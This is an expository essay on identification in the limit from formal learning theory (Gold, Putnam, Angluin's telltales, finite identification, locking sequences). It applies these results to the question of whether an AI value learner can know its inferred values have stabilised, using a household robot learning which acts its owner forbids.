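# Identification in the limit and value learning: can an AI system know that its inferred human values have stabilised?

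## What value learning is and what it means to learn in the limit

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people want from evidence such as what they do, which of two options they pick, and how they answer when asked. Its appeal is that nobody has to write those wants down in advance. Identification in the limit, an older idea from the mathematical logic of the 1960s, describes a learner that revises its guess as evidence comes in and is sure to settle on a right one after finitely many revisions, though possibly without any sign that the last revision has happened. Applied to value learning, this raises the practical question of whether anyone can know, when a system stops revising its picture of human values, that it has stopped for good.

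### Values as something to infer

Most technical work represents what a person values by a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number, with higher numbers for better ones. A reward function for chess is easy to write. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give it as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and a program with those three numbers can reach superhuman strength by playing against itself. Writing one for cleaning a table is harder because, although almost anyone can recognise a clean table, nobody has a formula for how many points a robot should lose for leaving crumbs, or for moving the vase to the floor to get at them.

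The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. At each step a person is in some state *s* and takes an action *a*, which brings a reward *r(s, a)*; the world then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on *s* and *a*. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The model takes the person to act so as to maximise the expected value of

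*r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + …*

With β at 0.9, a reward of 12 two steps away is worth 9.72 now, so this person would rather have 10 immediately. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), as Ng and Russell (2000) posed it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, is the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. If a driver regularly takes the slow road along the river when the motorway is clear, that is some evidence that she cares about scenery or quiet. Google Maps has applied IRL to 110 million trips, which Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published real-world use of the method. The 360-million-parameter model captures how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and its recommendations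 improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Drivers are not perfectly consistent, and the models allow for this. In the version now in common use, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its long-run value. If two routes differ by one unit of value, the driver takes the better one about 73 per cent of the time.

Copying what people do works in circumstances like those already recorded, but inferring a reward function also lets a system predict what they would do in new ones. Economists have long used a related method, dynamic discrete choice, for this purpose. Denmark, for example, has taxed new cars heavily for so long that its history holds little evidence of what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what the same people would buy under other rates.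 However, a mistake in the inferred preferences also affects predictions about new circumstances, where the old data can't be used to detect it.

Comparisons are another source of evidence. An optician, for example, infers which lens a patient prefers by asking which of two is clearer. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats methods of this kind as an alternative to classical IRL. They learn a reward function from judgements between pairs of trajectories (recorded stretches of behaviour). Comparisons can also be inferred without anyone being asked. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), they come from people stepping in to correct a robot. The corrected movement counts as preferred to the one it replaced, and the timing of the correction supports further comparisons among the robot's immediately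 preceding actions.

Much of this work relies on two assumptions. The first is that the evidence can single out a reward function, though Ng and Russell had already found that many different ones may fit the same behaviour. The second is that the target does not change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reviews several methods for learning from uncertain or error-prone people and observes that all of them assume the person's policy is fixed over time.

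### Ambitious value learning

Much IRL aims only for a machine that performs about as well as the person it watched. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* defines "ambitious value learning" as the larger aim of learning, from human behaviour, an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about. The function must capture this well enough that an AI system maximising it would achieve better outcomes for people than they could achieve themselves. A utility function, much like a reward function, assigns a score, which may depend on the whole history of events.

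The essay treats this as a way to define the behaviour people would want, leaving aside how to compute it. It therefore assumes the learner has unlimited computing power and data. To collect data, the learner may place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of the life that led there, and observe what the person does. Even then, according to the essay, ambitious value learning is likely to be difficult and is probably the wrong thing to aim for.

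The generous assumptions rule out three problems that can arise in practice. The learned utility function may stop being valid when circumstances change, the search for a good function may get stuck on a poor one, and the system may use the function to choose actions before it has converged.

The last of these problems matters most here. Suppose a planning system has inferred from a town's commuting records that people want shorter journeys, but has no evidence yet of how they feel about the lime trees along the main avenue. It cuts down the trees to widen the road. Evidence from the following spring corrects its guess about what people want, but by then the trees are gone. With unlimited data, the system could finish learning before it acted, but a real system has to act at some finite stage, and somebody has to judge whether it has learned enough by then.

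### A learner as a rule for guessing

Formal learning theory, the field that grew out of identification in the limit, describes learning using an evidence stream, a hypothesis class and a learner. The evidence stream is an endless sequence of observations, *e₁, e₂, e₃* and so on, of which the learner has seen only a finite beginning at any time. The hypothesis class is the set of answers the learner considers possible. The learner is a rule *L* that takes any finite beginning of a stream and returns a guess from the class. It need not be intelligent or hold beliefs.

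Such a learner identifies the answer in the limit if, on every stream the problem allows, there is a stage *n* and a correct hypothesis *H* such that

*L(e₁, …, eₘ) = H for every m ≥ n.*

The stage *n* may differ from stream to stream, and the definition does not require anyone to be able to compute it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002, current version June 2026) illustrates the definition with an ornithologist who inspects ravens one at a time and wants to know whether all of them are black. A bold method guesses "all black" after the first black raven and keeps that guess unless a raven of another colour turns up. Whatever colours the ravens are, this method eventually settles on the right answer about the ones it observes. A sceptical method concludes only what the evidence entails, so if every raven is black, it never answers the question.

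"Some raven is not black" is verifiable, which means that if it is true, a finite amount of evidence will eventually prove it. "All ravens are black" is refutable, which means that if it is false, a finite amount of evidence will eventually disprove it. It is not verifiable, because no finite number of black ravens can prove it.

### Questions no program decides

The learner defined above may be any rule, including one that no machine could follow. An AI system is a program, so it can follow only rules that a program can compute. Logicians call a function recursive, or computable, if some program halts with the right answer on every input. Addition is recursive, and so is the function that tests whether a number is prime.

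The standard example of an undecidable question, from Alan Turing's 1936 work, is whether a given program will ever halt on a given input. Suppose a program *T* always answered this correctly. Then a programmer could write a second program, *D*, that takes the text of any program and uses *T* to find out whether that program halts when run on its own text. *D* then loops forever if the answer is yes and halts if it is no. When *D* is run on its own text, it does the opposite of what *T* answers, so *T* is wrong about *D*. Therefore no such *T* can exist.

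However, a program can answer the question if it is allowed to change its answer. It prints "no", starts running the program in question, and prints "yes" if that program ever halts. The last answer printed is always right, and the procedure makes at most one mind change, the field's term for replacing one guess with another. But even after the screen has shown "no" for a year, the program being tested may still be about to halt. Questions that a program can answer in this revisable way are called limit-computable.

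### From 1965 to 1967

E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam published this idea in consecutive papers in the March 1965 issue of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Gold worked at Lear Siegler's research laboratories in Santa Monica, and Putnam was a philosopher at MIT.

*Limiting recursion* (Gold, 1965) considers algorithms that produce an infinite sequence of guesses. Such an algorithm solves a problem "in the limit" if, from some finite point on, all its guesses are correct and identical. The guesses must be identical because a problem may have several correct answers, and the algorithm could otherwise switch between them forever.

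In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Putnam (1965) relaxed the ordinary notion of a decision procedure in two ways. The machine may change its answer any finite number of times, as long as its last answer is correct, and there need not be a way to tell whether it has finished. Putnam described the sets that such a machine can decide as decidable by "empirical" means. Someone who always trusts the latest answer will make finitely many mistakes and then be right, but "we are never sure that we have the correct answer". Putnam's immediate aim was to answer a technical question in logic about how simple the models of consistent formulas can be, but he also worked out exactly which questions trial and error can answer.

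Gold wrote a memorandum for the RAND Corporation in 1964 called "Language identification in the limit", and published a paper of the same title in *Information and Control* in May 1967. The paper turned the idea into a theory of learning from evidence. Gold defined a language as a set of strings over a finite alphabet. The learner knows which class of languages the unknown one comes from. At each time step it receives one piece of information and names a language, and this continues forever. Gold studied two main kinds of evidence. A text lists every string in the language at least once, in any order. An informant goes through all strings and labels each as in or out of the language. What a learner can achieve depends heavily on which kind it gets. Johnson (2004) describes how one of Gold's theorems was then used in the dispute over whether children are born with knowledge of language, since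 children seem to hear plenty of correct sentences and few that anyone marks as wrong.

Putnam's 1965 machine has the whole question from the start, and it can be wrong only because it has not computed for long enough. Gold's 1967 learner can be wrong because the decisive evidence has not arrived, and more computing cannot make up for that. A system that infers human values may well have both problems. The distinction between text and informant also roughly carries over to value learning. A record of what someone chose resembles a text, and a person who would answer yes or no about every possible option would be an informant.

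### Stopped, right, and able to tell

A learner's guess has stabilised if it will never change again, whether or not it is correct. The learner has converged if its guess has stabilised and is correct. It can tell that its guess is correct if the evidence so far, together with its assumptions, rules out every alternative.

Suppose a program orders lunch for an office worker, Ines. It considers two hypotheses, that she never wants meat and that there is at least one meat dish she wants. It guesses the first until she picks a meat dish, then switches permanently to the second.

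Suppose Ines loves duck and dislikes all other meat, and the canteen never serves duck. The program's guess is "never" on the first day and on every day after that. It has stopped changing and it is wrong. No cleverer rule would help, because a vegetarian Ines would have left exactly the same record, and a rule that sees the same record makes the same guess. Stopping is cheap in any case. A program that printed "never" and ignored every lunch would be perfectly stable, and a programmer could prove as much by reading its code. (Nor does being right imply having stopped: a program that switched its guess every day would be right every other day.)

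Now suppose the canteen eventually serves every dish, and Ines chooses meat whenever it offers a meat dish she wants. If she picks the duck on day 40, the program switches, and all three answers are yes from then on. This holds only if her choices reflect what she wants. If she took the duck to please a colleague, the program has inferred her wants wrongly and its certainty is unjustified.

If Ines is a vegetarian, the program has been right since the first morning and will never change its guess. It has converged, but it cannot confirm this from the record, because someone who will order duck on day 41 could also start with forty vegetable lunches in a row. The same problem remains after four thousand lunches. This matters little while the program orders one lunch at a time, but it matters more if the program is about to sign a ten-year contract with a vegetarian caterer.

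## What identification in the limit guarantees

A program that ignored Ines's lunches and always guessed "she never wants meat" would be right if she were a vegetarian, but it wouldn't have learned this. Similarly, *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) points out that learning a single language is trivial, because for any language there is a learner that always names it, whatever data it sees. The definition of identification in the limit therefore requires one learner to succeed on every target in a class.

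### The definition

Written out for a hypothesis class *C*, the requirement on a learner *L* is that

*for every target T in C and every evidence stream e₁, e₂, e₃, … for T, there is a stage n such that L(e₁, …, eₘ) = T for every m ≥ n.*

The class is identifiable if some learner meets this requirement. The designer must fix the learner before knowing the target or how the evidence will arrive. The stage *n* comes after both in the requirement, so it can differ between targets, and between evidence streams for the same target. If "there is a stage *n*" came first, the learner would have to be right about every target by the same deadline. The learner also doesn't have to announce that it has finished, as it would under the stricter standard of finite identification.

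### Forbidden acts

Suppose a household robot's possible acts are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on without end, and its owner Marta's values consist only of the set of acts she forbids. That set is {3, 7, 20}, where 3 is opening her letters, 7 is phoning her mother and 20 is selling the piano. Each day she names one forbidden act or says nothing. She may repeat herself and take as long as she likes, but she never names an act she allows, and she eventually names every act she forbids. Her reports are a text in Gold's sense, with silences added so that a person who forbids nothing also has an evidence stream.

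The learner guesses the set of acts it has heard so far.

| Day | Marta's report | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | silence | nothing forbidden |
| 2 | 7 | {7} |
| 3 | 7 | {7} |
| 4 | 3 | {3, 7} |
| 5 to 899 | silence | {3, 7} |
| 900 | 20 | {3, 7, 20} |

This learner succeeds for any finite set *F* of forbidden acts. On some day *n*, Marta names the last act in *F* that she had not yet named. The learner never hears of an act outside *F*, so its guess stays at *F* from then on. If *F* is empty, the guess is right from the start. Lange and colleagues give the same learner, for finite languages, as one of the simplest examples in the field.

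Before day *n* the guess is always too small, so the learner's only mistake is to treat forbidden acts as allowed. For the first 899 days of the stream in the table, the robot's guess doesn't rule out selling the piano. The learner would also have converged if Marta had mentioned the piano on day 2 or day 90,000 instead.

The manufacturer could not guarantee a correct guess by day 1,000. Suppose Marta's neighbour Nils forbids only {3, 7}. Both could spend the first thousand days naming only 3 and 7, with Marta leaving 20 for later. The learner would then have the same record for both and make the same guess, which would be wrong for at least one of them. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives this argument for any two languages that share some sentences, and concludes that very few classes of languages are identifiable when the time to convergence has a fixed limit.

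Children learn their language in a limited time, after about 4.3 million sentences on one estimate that Johnson cites. But they only have to cope with roughly normal surroundings, whereas Gold's learner has to cope with every possible stream, however odd or repetitive. A deadline for the robot would likewise need some restriction on the evidence. If Marta promised to name all her forbidden acts within a month, the learner would be right by then, but the guarantee would come from her promise, not from the learner.

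### One more hypothesis

If we add one hypothesis to the class, that Marta forbids every act, no learner can identify the enlarged class from a text. Gold proved this in 1967 for any class that contains all the finite sets and at least one infinite set.

To see why, suppose some learner *L* could do it. We name act 0 every day until *L* guesses {0}, which it must eventually do because 0, 0, 0, … is a complete text for a person who forbids only act 0. We then name act 1 every day until *L* guesses {0, 1}, which it must do for the same reason, and continue with act 2, act 3 and so on. The resulting stream includes every act, so it is a text for a person who forbids everything. But on this stream *L* guesses {0}, then {0, 1}, then {0, 1, 2}, and never settles, which contradicts our assumption.

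The proof assumes nothing about how *L* works, so it applies to every rule that maps finite records to guesses. Johnson lists several writers who thought a sensible bias, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses, would avoid the result. Others suggested that a learner could treat silence as indirect evidence. The robot might reason that if Marta has talked for years without mentioning act 5, she probably allows it. That inference is reasonable, but a robot that makes it is still following a rule from finite records to guesses.

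Suppose instead that the robot concludes that Marta forbids everything once she has named 1,000 different acts. It is then right about people who forbid everything and people who forbid fewer than 1,000 acts, but permanently wrong about anyone who forbids exactly 1,000. Any threshold the designers choose leaves the robot unable to learn some finite sets.

Whether a class of languages can be identified in the limit depends on how the languages relate to one another. Johnson stresses that the complexity of individual languages plays no part in Gold's theorem. An infinite class in which no two languages share a sentence, for example, is trivially learnable. Marta's case is hard because one candidate contains an endless chain of smaller ones that together cover everything in it. The complexity of human values may also make them hard to learn, as people often say, but it is not the difficulty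 here, since "everything is forbidden" is about as simple as a hypothesis can be.

### What labels restore

The learner can easily identify the enlarged class from an informant, who labels every act as forbidden or allowed. It guesses that everything is forbidden until it sees an act labelled "allowed", and then guesses the set of acts labelled "forbidden" so far. If Marta forbids everything, it never changes its first guess. If she forbids only a finite set, an allowed act eventually appears, and the learner then proceeds as it did for the original class.

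Every countable class is identifiable from an informant, a result that *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) credits to Gold. A class is countable if a single endless list can include all its members. The learner guesses the first hypothesis on the list that agrees with every label so far. Only finitely many hypotheses come before the true one, and each disagrees with the truth about at least one act. Once the label for that act arrives, the learner drops the hypothesis for good. The true hypothesis never conflicts with a label, so the learner reaches it and stays there.

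The restriction to countable classes is mild, because any class whose members all have finite descriptions in some fixed language is countable. The class of all sets of acts is uncountable, but there are only countably many finite records of labels. A learner can therefore make only countably many different guesses, and most sets of acts are never among them.

Working down a list fails on a text because a text can contradict only guesses that are too small. If Marta forbids {3, 7, 20} and the learner guesses "everything", every report she makes fits the guess. Lange and colleagues note that a learner cannot detect an overgeneralised hypothesis from text. According to the abstract of Gold's paper in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, context-sensitive languages, a very broad class, are learnable from an informant, but not even the regular languages, which a machine with a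 fixed finite memory can recognise, are learnable from a text.

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) found the same gap in hallucination detection. Their detector receives a stream of true statements and must decide, in the limit, whether a language model ever produces a false one. They proved that a detector exists for a countable collection of possible worlds exactly when the collection is identifiable from text. If experts also supply false statements, labelled as false, a detector exists for every countable collection. They take this as theoretical support for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The support is limited because the theorem requires every possible statement to be correctly labelled eventually, while human raters judge only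 a small sample and make mistakes.

### Telltales

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes a learner can identify from text alone. In the form that Li and colleagues give, a countable class is identifiable from text if and only if every hypothesis *g* in it has a telltale. This is a finite subset *T* of *g* such that no hypothesis *f* in the class satisfies

*T ⊆ f ⊊ g.*

No candidate that is a proper subset of *g* contains the whole telltale. Once the learner has heard the whole telltale, it can guess *g* without the risk that the truth is one of these smaller sets.

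Each finite set of forbidden acts is its own telltale. "Everything" has no telltale in the enlarged class, because any finite set of acts is itself a candidate and is smaller than "everything". Suppose the designers know that anyone who does not forbid everything forbids fewer than 1,000 acts. Then any 1,000 acts are a telltale for "everything", and a robot that switches its guess to "everything" after seeing 1,000 different forbidden acts will eventually be right about everyone left in the class.

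A class with infinitely many hypotheses can still be identifiable in the limit. One example is the class containing the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, among the positive integers. The single number 6 is a telltale for the multiples of 6. Any set in the class that contains 6 also contains all the multiples of 6, so it cannot be a strict subset of them. A learner can guess the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen. Karbasi and colleagues give this class as an example for which no hallucination detector exists. That appears to be a slip, since by their own theorem a detector exists whenever identification is possible.

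The learner for the general case again works down a list. It guesses the first hypothesis that contains everything heard so far and whose telltale has fully appeared. The true hypothesis eventually meets both conditions and continues to meet them. If a wrong hypothesis earlier on the list leaves out some member of the true set, that member eventually appears and rules it out. Otherwise the wrong hypothesis strictly contains the true set, and its telltale never fully appears, because the true set, like every other candidate strictly inside that hypothesis, lacks part of the telltale.

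Telltales are also necessary. If a learner identifies *g*, there must be some finite record of members of *g* after which it guesses *g* and no further members of *g*, in any order, would change that guess. Otherwise someone could present all of *g* and still make the learner change its guess forever. The acts in that record form a telltale. If a smaller candidate *f* contained them all, a person whose target was *f* could start with the same record and continue with members of *f*, which are also members of *g*, so the learner would wrongly keep guessing *g*.

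So far the learner may be any rule, computable or not. Lange and colleagues explain that a program also needs a procedure for listing the telltales, though the procedure need not indicate when a list is complete. They describe a class that a program can identify only if it sometimes abandons a guess that still fits all the evidence. They conclude that programs cannot always avoid guesses that are too large.

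### Hypotheses that evidence can refute

Angluin's condition applies to sets and texts, while the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as revised in June 2026, gives a theorem for evidence of any kind. Suppose there are finitely or countably many hypotheses, of which exactly one is correct. Then some learner identifies the correct one in the limit if and only if each hypothesis is a finite or countable disjunction of refutable hypotheses, meaning a possibly endless series of them joined by "or".

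The entry's example concerns swans, each either black or white. One hypothesis is that all but finitely many are white, and the other is that all but finitely many are black. After 100 white swans and 50 black ones, either group might be the exceptions, and the same is true of any other finite count, so a learner that kept its guess until the evidence contradicted it would never change it. But "all but finitely many are white" means that at most one is black, or at most two, or at most three, and so on, and enough black swans will refute any one of these limits if it is false. A learner that switches whenever more than 70 per cent of the swans so far count against its guess will settle on the right answer. Rules about conduct often have exceptions too. If Marta either allows or forbids car trips, with finitely many exceptions, and judges each trip, the same learner will settle on the right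 answer about her rule.

The theorem also explains the result for the forbidden acts. "Marta forbids exactly {3, 7, 20}" is not refutable from a text, because if she forbids only {3, 7}, the robot could wait forever for her to name act 20, the piano. But the claim breaks down into refutable parts: "she has named all three by day 1 and never names anything else, or she has named all three by day 2 and never names anything else", and so on.

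"Everything is forbidden" does not break down in this way, which follows from the entry's definitions. Suppose it were equivalent to "R₁ or R₂ or R₃ and so on", with each part refutable. Marta starts out silent. If she stayed silent forever, she would forbid nothing and R₁ would be false, so some finite stretch of silence must refute R₁. She then names act 0 and stays silent until her record refutes R₂, names act 1 and stays silent until it refutes R₃, and so on. Over the whole stream she names every act, so at least one part must be true, but her record has refuted every part, which is a contradiction.

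A learner with an informant, by contrast, can refute outright any false hypothesis of the form "she forbids exactly this set", because the hypothesis gets at least one act wrong and the learner will eventually see that act's label.

The entry points out that background knowledge can turn an unsolvable problem into a solvable one. Here, knowing that Marta does not forbid everything is enough. The designers supply that knowledge, and the guarantee depends on their being right. If Marta does forbid everything, the learner in the table will keep adding acts to its guess for as long as she keeps naming new ones.

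### Evidence from people

In practice, the prohibitions people state form an incomplete text. People tend to state a prohibition when someone is about to break it, so they may never mention a prohibited act that the robot never comes near.

Demonstrations are a text of the opposite set, the acts a person accepts. This makes a large difference even if the demonstrations are perfect. Suppose Marta forbids some finite set of acts, never does any of them, and eventually does everything else. From prohibitions this class was easy. From demonstrations no learner can identify it, because "nothing is forbidden" has no telltale: however many acts Marta has performed, the record also fits a person who forbids one act that she has not performed yet. The direction of the undetectable error changes as well. With prohibitions, a guess that is too large makes the robot needlessly timid. With demonstrations,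 it makes the robot too permissive, and nothing Marta does will ever count against it. (If the robot only has to come up with further acts she accepts, without naming the whole set, its task is easier.)

Demonstrations are also imperfect when people are still learning to act well, so the usual assumption of near-optimal behaviour fails. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves guarantees for some ways of inferring these people's preferences and shows that other guarantees are impossible.

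Li and colleagues give an example in which one mistake prevents identification. In terms of the robot, suppose the designers know that Marta forbids exactly one act. If her demonstrations contain no mistakes, the robot can keep guessing the lowest-numbered act it has not yet seen her do, and its guess will eventually settle on the forbidden act. But if the record may contain one mistake, no learner succeeds. A record in which she does every act once fits any choice of forbidden act equally well, because doing that act could have been the mistake.

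In this example, the robot can handle errors much better with a different kind of evidence. Suppose each observation is a pair of acts, exactly one of which Marta forbids, and the robot does not learn which. Every correct pair includes the forbidden act, so the robot can count how many pairs leave out each act and guess the act with the lowest count. Li and colleagues prove that this kind of counting succeeds despite any finite number of wrong pairs, even if the learner does not know how many there are. However, such pairs cannot distinguish a set from its complement, because exactly the same pairs are correct for both.

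Comparisons of the form "this is better than that" show which of two acts a person prefers. If every act is either forbidden or allowed, and Marta ranks act 4 above act 3, she has in effect labelled act 4 as allowed and act 3 as forbidden. Comparisons can also cover conduct that a careful person would never demonstrate. In the experiments in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the compared trajectories came from a policy that took a completely random action with probability 0.8 and otherwise an action favoured by the value in question. Comparisons alone still provide less information than an informant, because a person who forbids everything and a person who forbids nothing would both call every pair a tie.

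### The short run

A long-standing objection, which the Stanford entry traces to Salmon (1991), is that convergence in the long run is compatible with any behaviour in the short run, however crazy. Suppose a learner guesses {12} for the first million days, whatever Marta says, and after that guesses the set of acts it has heard so far. Like the learner in the table, it identifies every finite set in the limit. The guarantee therefore gives no reason to prefer one learner to the other, or to trust either learner's guess on any particular day.

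Learning theorists reply that a learner can aim for more than convergence. If it should also have stable beliefs, meaning that it changes its guess as few times as possible in the worst case, it has much less freedom in the short run. Suppose Marta forbids at most three acts. The learner in the table changes its guess at most three times, but a learner that starts with {12} can need four changes. If Marta stays silent, this learner must eventually switch to "nothing forbidden", or it would be wrong about people who forbid nothing. She can then name three acts one by one, each requiring another change.

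The entry applies the same reasoning to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. An emerald is "grue" with respect to some date if it is green and examined before that date, or blue and examined later. The green emeralds seen so far fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" for any future date. A learner that guesses "green" changes its mind at most once, if a blue emerald turns up. A learner that predicts a switch to blue may have to change its mind when the emeralds stay green, and again if a blue one appears later. According to the entry, when the number of changes has an upper limit, a learner that keeps to the lowest possible limit must either withhold judgement or guess the uniquely simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, in a precise sense of "simplest".

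This answers Salmon's objection for problems that have such a limit. The class of all finite sets has no such limit, because Marta might forbid any number of acts. The reply also counts changes of mind but ignores how harmful the mistakes are. Suppose a cautious manufacturer has the robot presume that act 20 is forbidden until Marta has named three other acts or 1,000 days have passed without her mentioning act 20. On the stream in the table, this learner would have kept the piano in the house. But in the worst case it also needs four changes, so the demand for stability rules it out along with the learner that guesses {12} for no reason.

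## Why a learner that has converged may not know it

Putnam's remark that we are "never sure" of having the correct answer from a trial-and-error machine also applies to Gold's learner. Gold similarly wrote in 1967 that the learner "must go on processing the information forever", because later information could always force it to change its guess (quoted in Gierasimczuk 2010, *Knowing One's Limits*).

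The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows William James's phrase "no bell tolls" for the moment when science finds the right answer. The manufacturer of Marta's robot can prove, before she has said a word, that the robot will end up with the correct set of forbidden acts, provided the set is finite and she eventually names all of it. On day 900 the robot's guess becomes {3, 7, 20}, which is correct and final, but nobody can prove this from the record of her reports alone.

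### Problems that do have a bell

In finite identification, the learner may wait as long as it needs before making a single guess, which must be correct for every target in the class and every evidence stream. *Learning Recursive Functions* (Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes a version in which the learner may change its guess at every step, but the first guess it repeats must be its last. In both versions, an observer can tell when the learner has finished. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a learner must both converge and know with certainty that its guess is true.

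Suppose every customer forbids act 0, which is starting a fire, and exactly one other act. The robot says nothing until it hears an act other than 0, and then announces the pair. It has no deadline, since a customer could repeat "0" for ten years, but it can tell when it has finished. (Having a deadline is a stronger condition. A learner that is sure to be right by day 1,000 can wait until day 1,000 and announce its guess then.)

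The robot succeeds because every hypothesis *g* in this class has a definite telltale. This is a finite subset *D* of *g* such that, for every hypothesis *f* in the class,

*if D ⊆ f, then f = g.*

Angluin's telltales, which settle whether a class is identifiable in the limit, only have to exclude candidates smaller than *g*, whereas a definite telltale has to exclude every other candidate, including the larger ones. Here the act other than 0 excludes them all by itself.

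A class is finitely identifiable from text if and only if each of its hypotheses has a definite telltale. Gierasimczuk credits this result to work by Mukouchi and by Lange and Zeugmann in 1992. If the telltales exist, the learner waits until the record contains one and then announces the matching hypothesis. Conversely, suppose a learner that finitely identifies the class announces *g* after some finite record. If another hypothesis *f* also contained every act in that record, a customer whose target was *f* could begin with the same reports, and the learner would wrongly announce *g*. So no other hypothesis contains all the acts in the record, which makes them a definite telltale for *g*.

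A program also needs a procedure that produces the whole telltale for any given hypothesis. Gierasimczuk shows that even with such a procedure, some finitely identifiable classes have no program that always gives the answer as soon as the evidence determines it.

A robot with only a few hypotheses may still be unable to become certain which is right. If a customer forbids {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} or {0, 1, 2, 3}, the robot can become certain only of the last, because a customer who has named 0 and 1 may still name 2, and then 3. Certainty also depends on which alternatives the designers allowed. Hearing "3" is enough if the alternatives are that the customer forbids 3 alone or 7 alone, but not if they are 3 alone or both 3 and 7.

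### Why the robot cannot announce {3, 7, 20}

Now suppose customers can forbid any finite set of acts, and the robot announces {3, 7, 20} on day *n* of Marta's stream. Another customer, Olga, forbids {3, 7, 20, 41}. She could have made the same reports as Marta up to day *n* and named act 41 the day after. The robot would then have wrongly announced {3, 7, 20} to Olga. A robot that makes only correct announcements therefore never announces {3, 7, 20}. The same argument, with one extra act, applies to every other finite set, so no hypothesis in this class has a definite telltale.

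Full labelling makes every countable class identifiable in the limit, but it doesn't let a learner know that it has converged. By day *n* an informant has labelled only finitely many acts. Act 41 may be among them, labelled "allowed", which rules out Olga's list. But some act, say act 5,000, still has no label, and a customer who forbids {3, 7, 20, 5000} would have given the same labels so far.

Certainty requires a narrower class. If the designers know that every customer forbids exactly three acts, any three named acts are a definite telltale. If the robot is capable of only 10,000 acts, an informant will eventually label them all. A text would still leave the robot uncertain, because Marta may forbid an act she has not yet mentioned. Marta could also tell the robot that her list is complete, but the robot would then be relying on her to know that, and she may never have thought about most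 of the acts.

The proof depends only on the record the robot has seen, so it also applies to an auditor who reads that record and the robot's source code. The auditor may be able to tell from the code how the robot would respond to a report of act 41, but not whether such a report is coming. There may also be no algorithm for determining whether and when a learner's outputs converge, as Case and Jain note.

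### Locking sequences

A successful learner's guess still becomes fixed in a precise sense. The proof that telltales are necessary relied on a finite record that brings the learner to the target, after which no further report about that target changes its guess. Learning theorists call such a record a locking sequence, an idea that goes back to Blum and Blum's *Toward a Mathematical Theory of Inductive Inference* (1975). For the learner that guesses the acts heard so far, any record made up of 3, 7 and 20, with or without repetitions and silences, is a locking sequence for {3, 7, 20}.

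The robot cannot simply watch for a locking sequence and announce its guess when one appears, because a record locks a guess only for a particular target. The record 3, 7, 20 is a locking sequence for Marta's set but not for Olga's, since Olga will eventually name act 41 and the robot will then change its guess. To recognise that its guess is locked, the robot would have to know whose list it is hearing, which is what it is trying to find out.

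A learner can also converge without ever reaching a locking sequence. One such learner guesses the set of acts it has heard so far, except on the first silent day, when it guesses {12}. It identifies every finite set, because the exception lasts only one day. If a customer forbids only act 3 and says "3" every day, the learner guesses {3} from the first day and never changes its guess. But the rules always allow a silent day, which would change the guess to {12}, so the guess is permanent only because this customer is never silent.

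### Learners that always settle

A learner may also settle when the target lies outside its hypothesis class. *Learnability and Positive Equivalence Relations* (Belanger, Gao and colleagues, 2020) defines a confident learner as one that identifies every target in its class and also settles on some guess for every text of any set, including sets outside the class.

Suppose the designers assume that each customer forbids at most three acts, and program the robot to guess the set of the first three different acts it hears. This learner is confident. If Olga names 3, 7 and 20 first, its guess stays at {3, 7, 20} forever, even after she names act 41. Marta's robot ends with the same guess, which is just as stable, so the stability of a guess does not show that it is right.

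Every finitely identifiable class has a confident learner, and every class with a confident learner is identifiable in the limit. Belanger and colleagues explain that neither statement holds in reverse. The class of sets with at most three acts has a confident learner but is not finitely identifiable, because a customer who has named only 3 and 7 may still name a third act. The class of all finite sets is identifiable in the limit but has no confident learner, because a customer could name a new act each time the robot guessed exactly the acts she had named so far, forcing it to change its guess forever.

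A learner that never stops changing its guesses is not necessarily still making mistakes. Belanger and colleagues also discuss behaviourally correct learners, whose guesses are all correct from some point on, although the descriptions may keep changing. If a value-learning system rewrote its reward function every night as a different but equivalent formula, a monitor that compared the text of the formulas would never report that the system had settled.

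### Learners that can reject their own assumptions

A reliable learner never settles on a wrong guess, so one that has stabilised has converged, but an onlooker still can't tell that it has stabilised. If the target lies outside its class, a reliable learner keeps changing its guess forever. The learner that guesses the acts heard so far is reliable, since its guess never settles for a customer who forbids infinitely many acts. According to a theorem in *Inductive Inference Machines That Can Refute Hypothesis Spaces* (Mukouchi and Arikawa, 1993), a class has a reliable learner from text exactly when it contains no infinite set, while every class the paper considers has one from labels.

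Mukouchi and Arikawa observed that designers cannot guarantee in advance that the hypothesis class contains the truth, and that if it does not, most learners will search forever. They therefore required a learner either to identify the target in the limit or, after finitely many observations, to declare that the class does not contain it and stop. This is easy when the class consists of sets of at most three acts, because the robot can declare this when it hears a fourth act.

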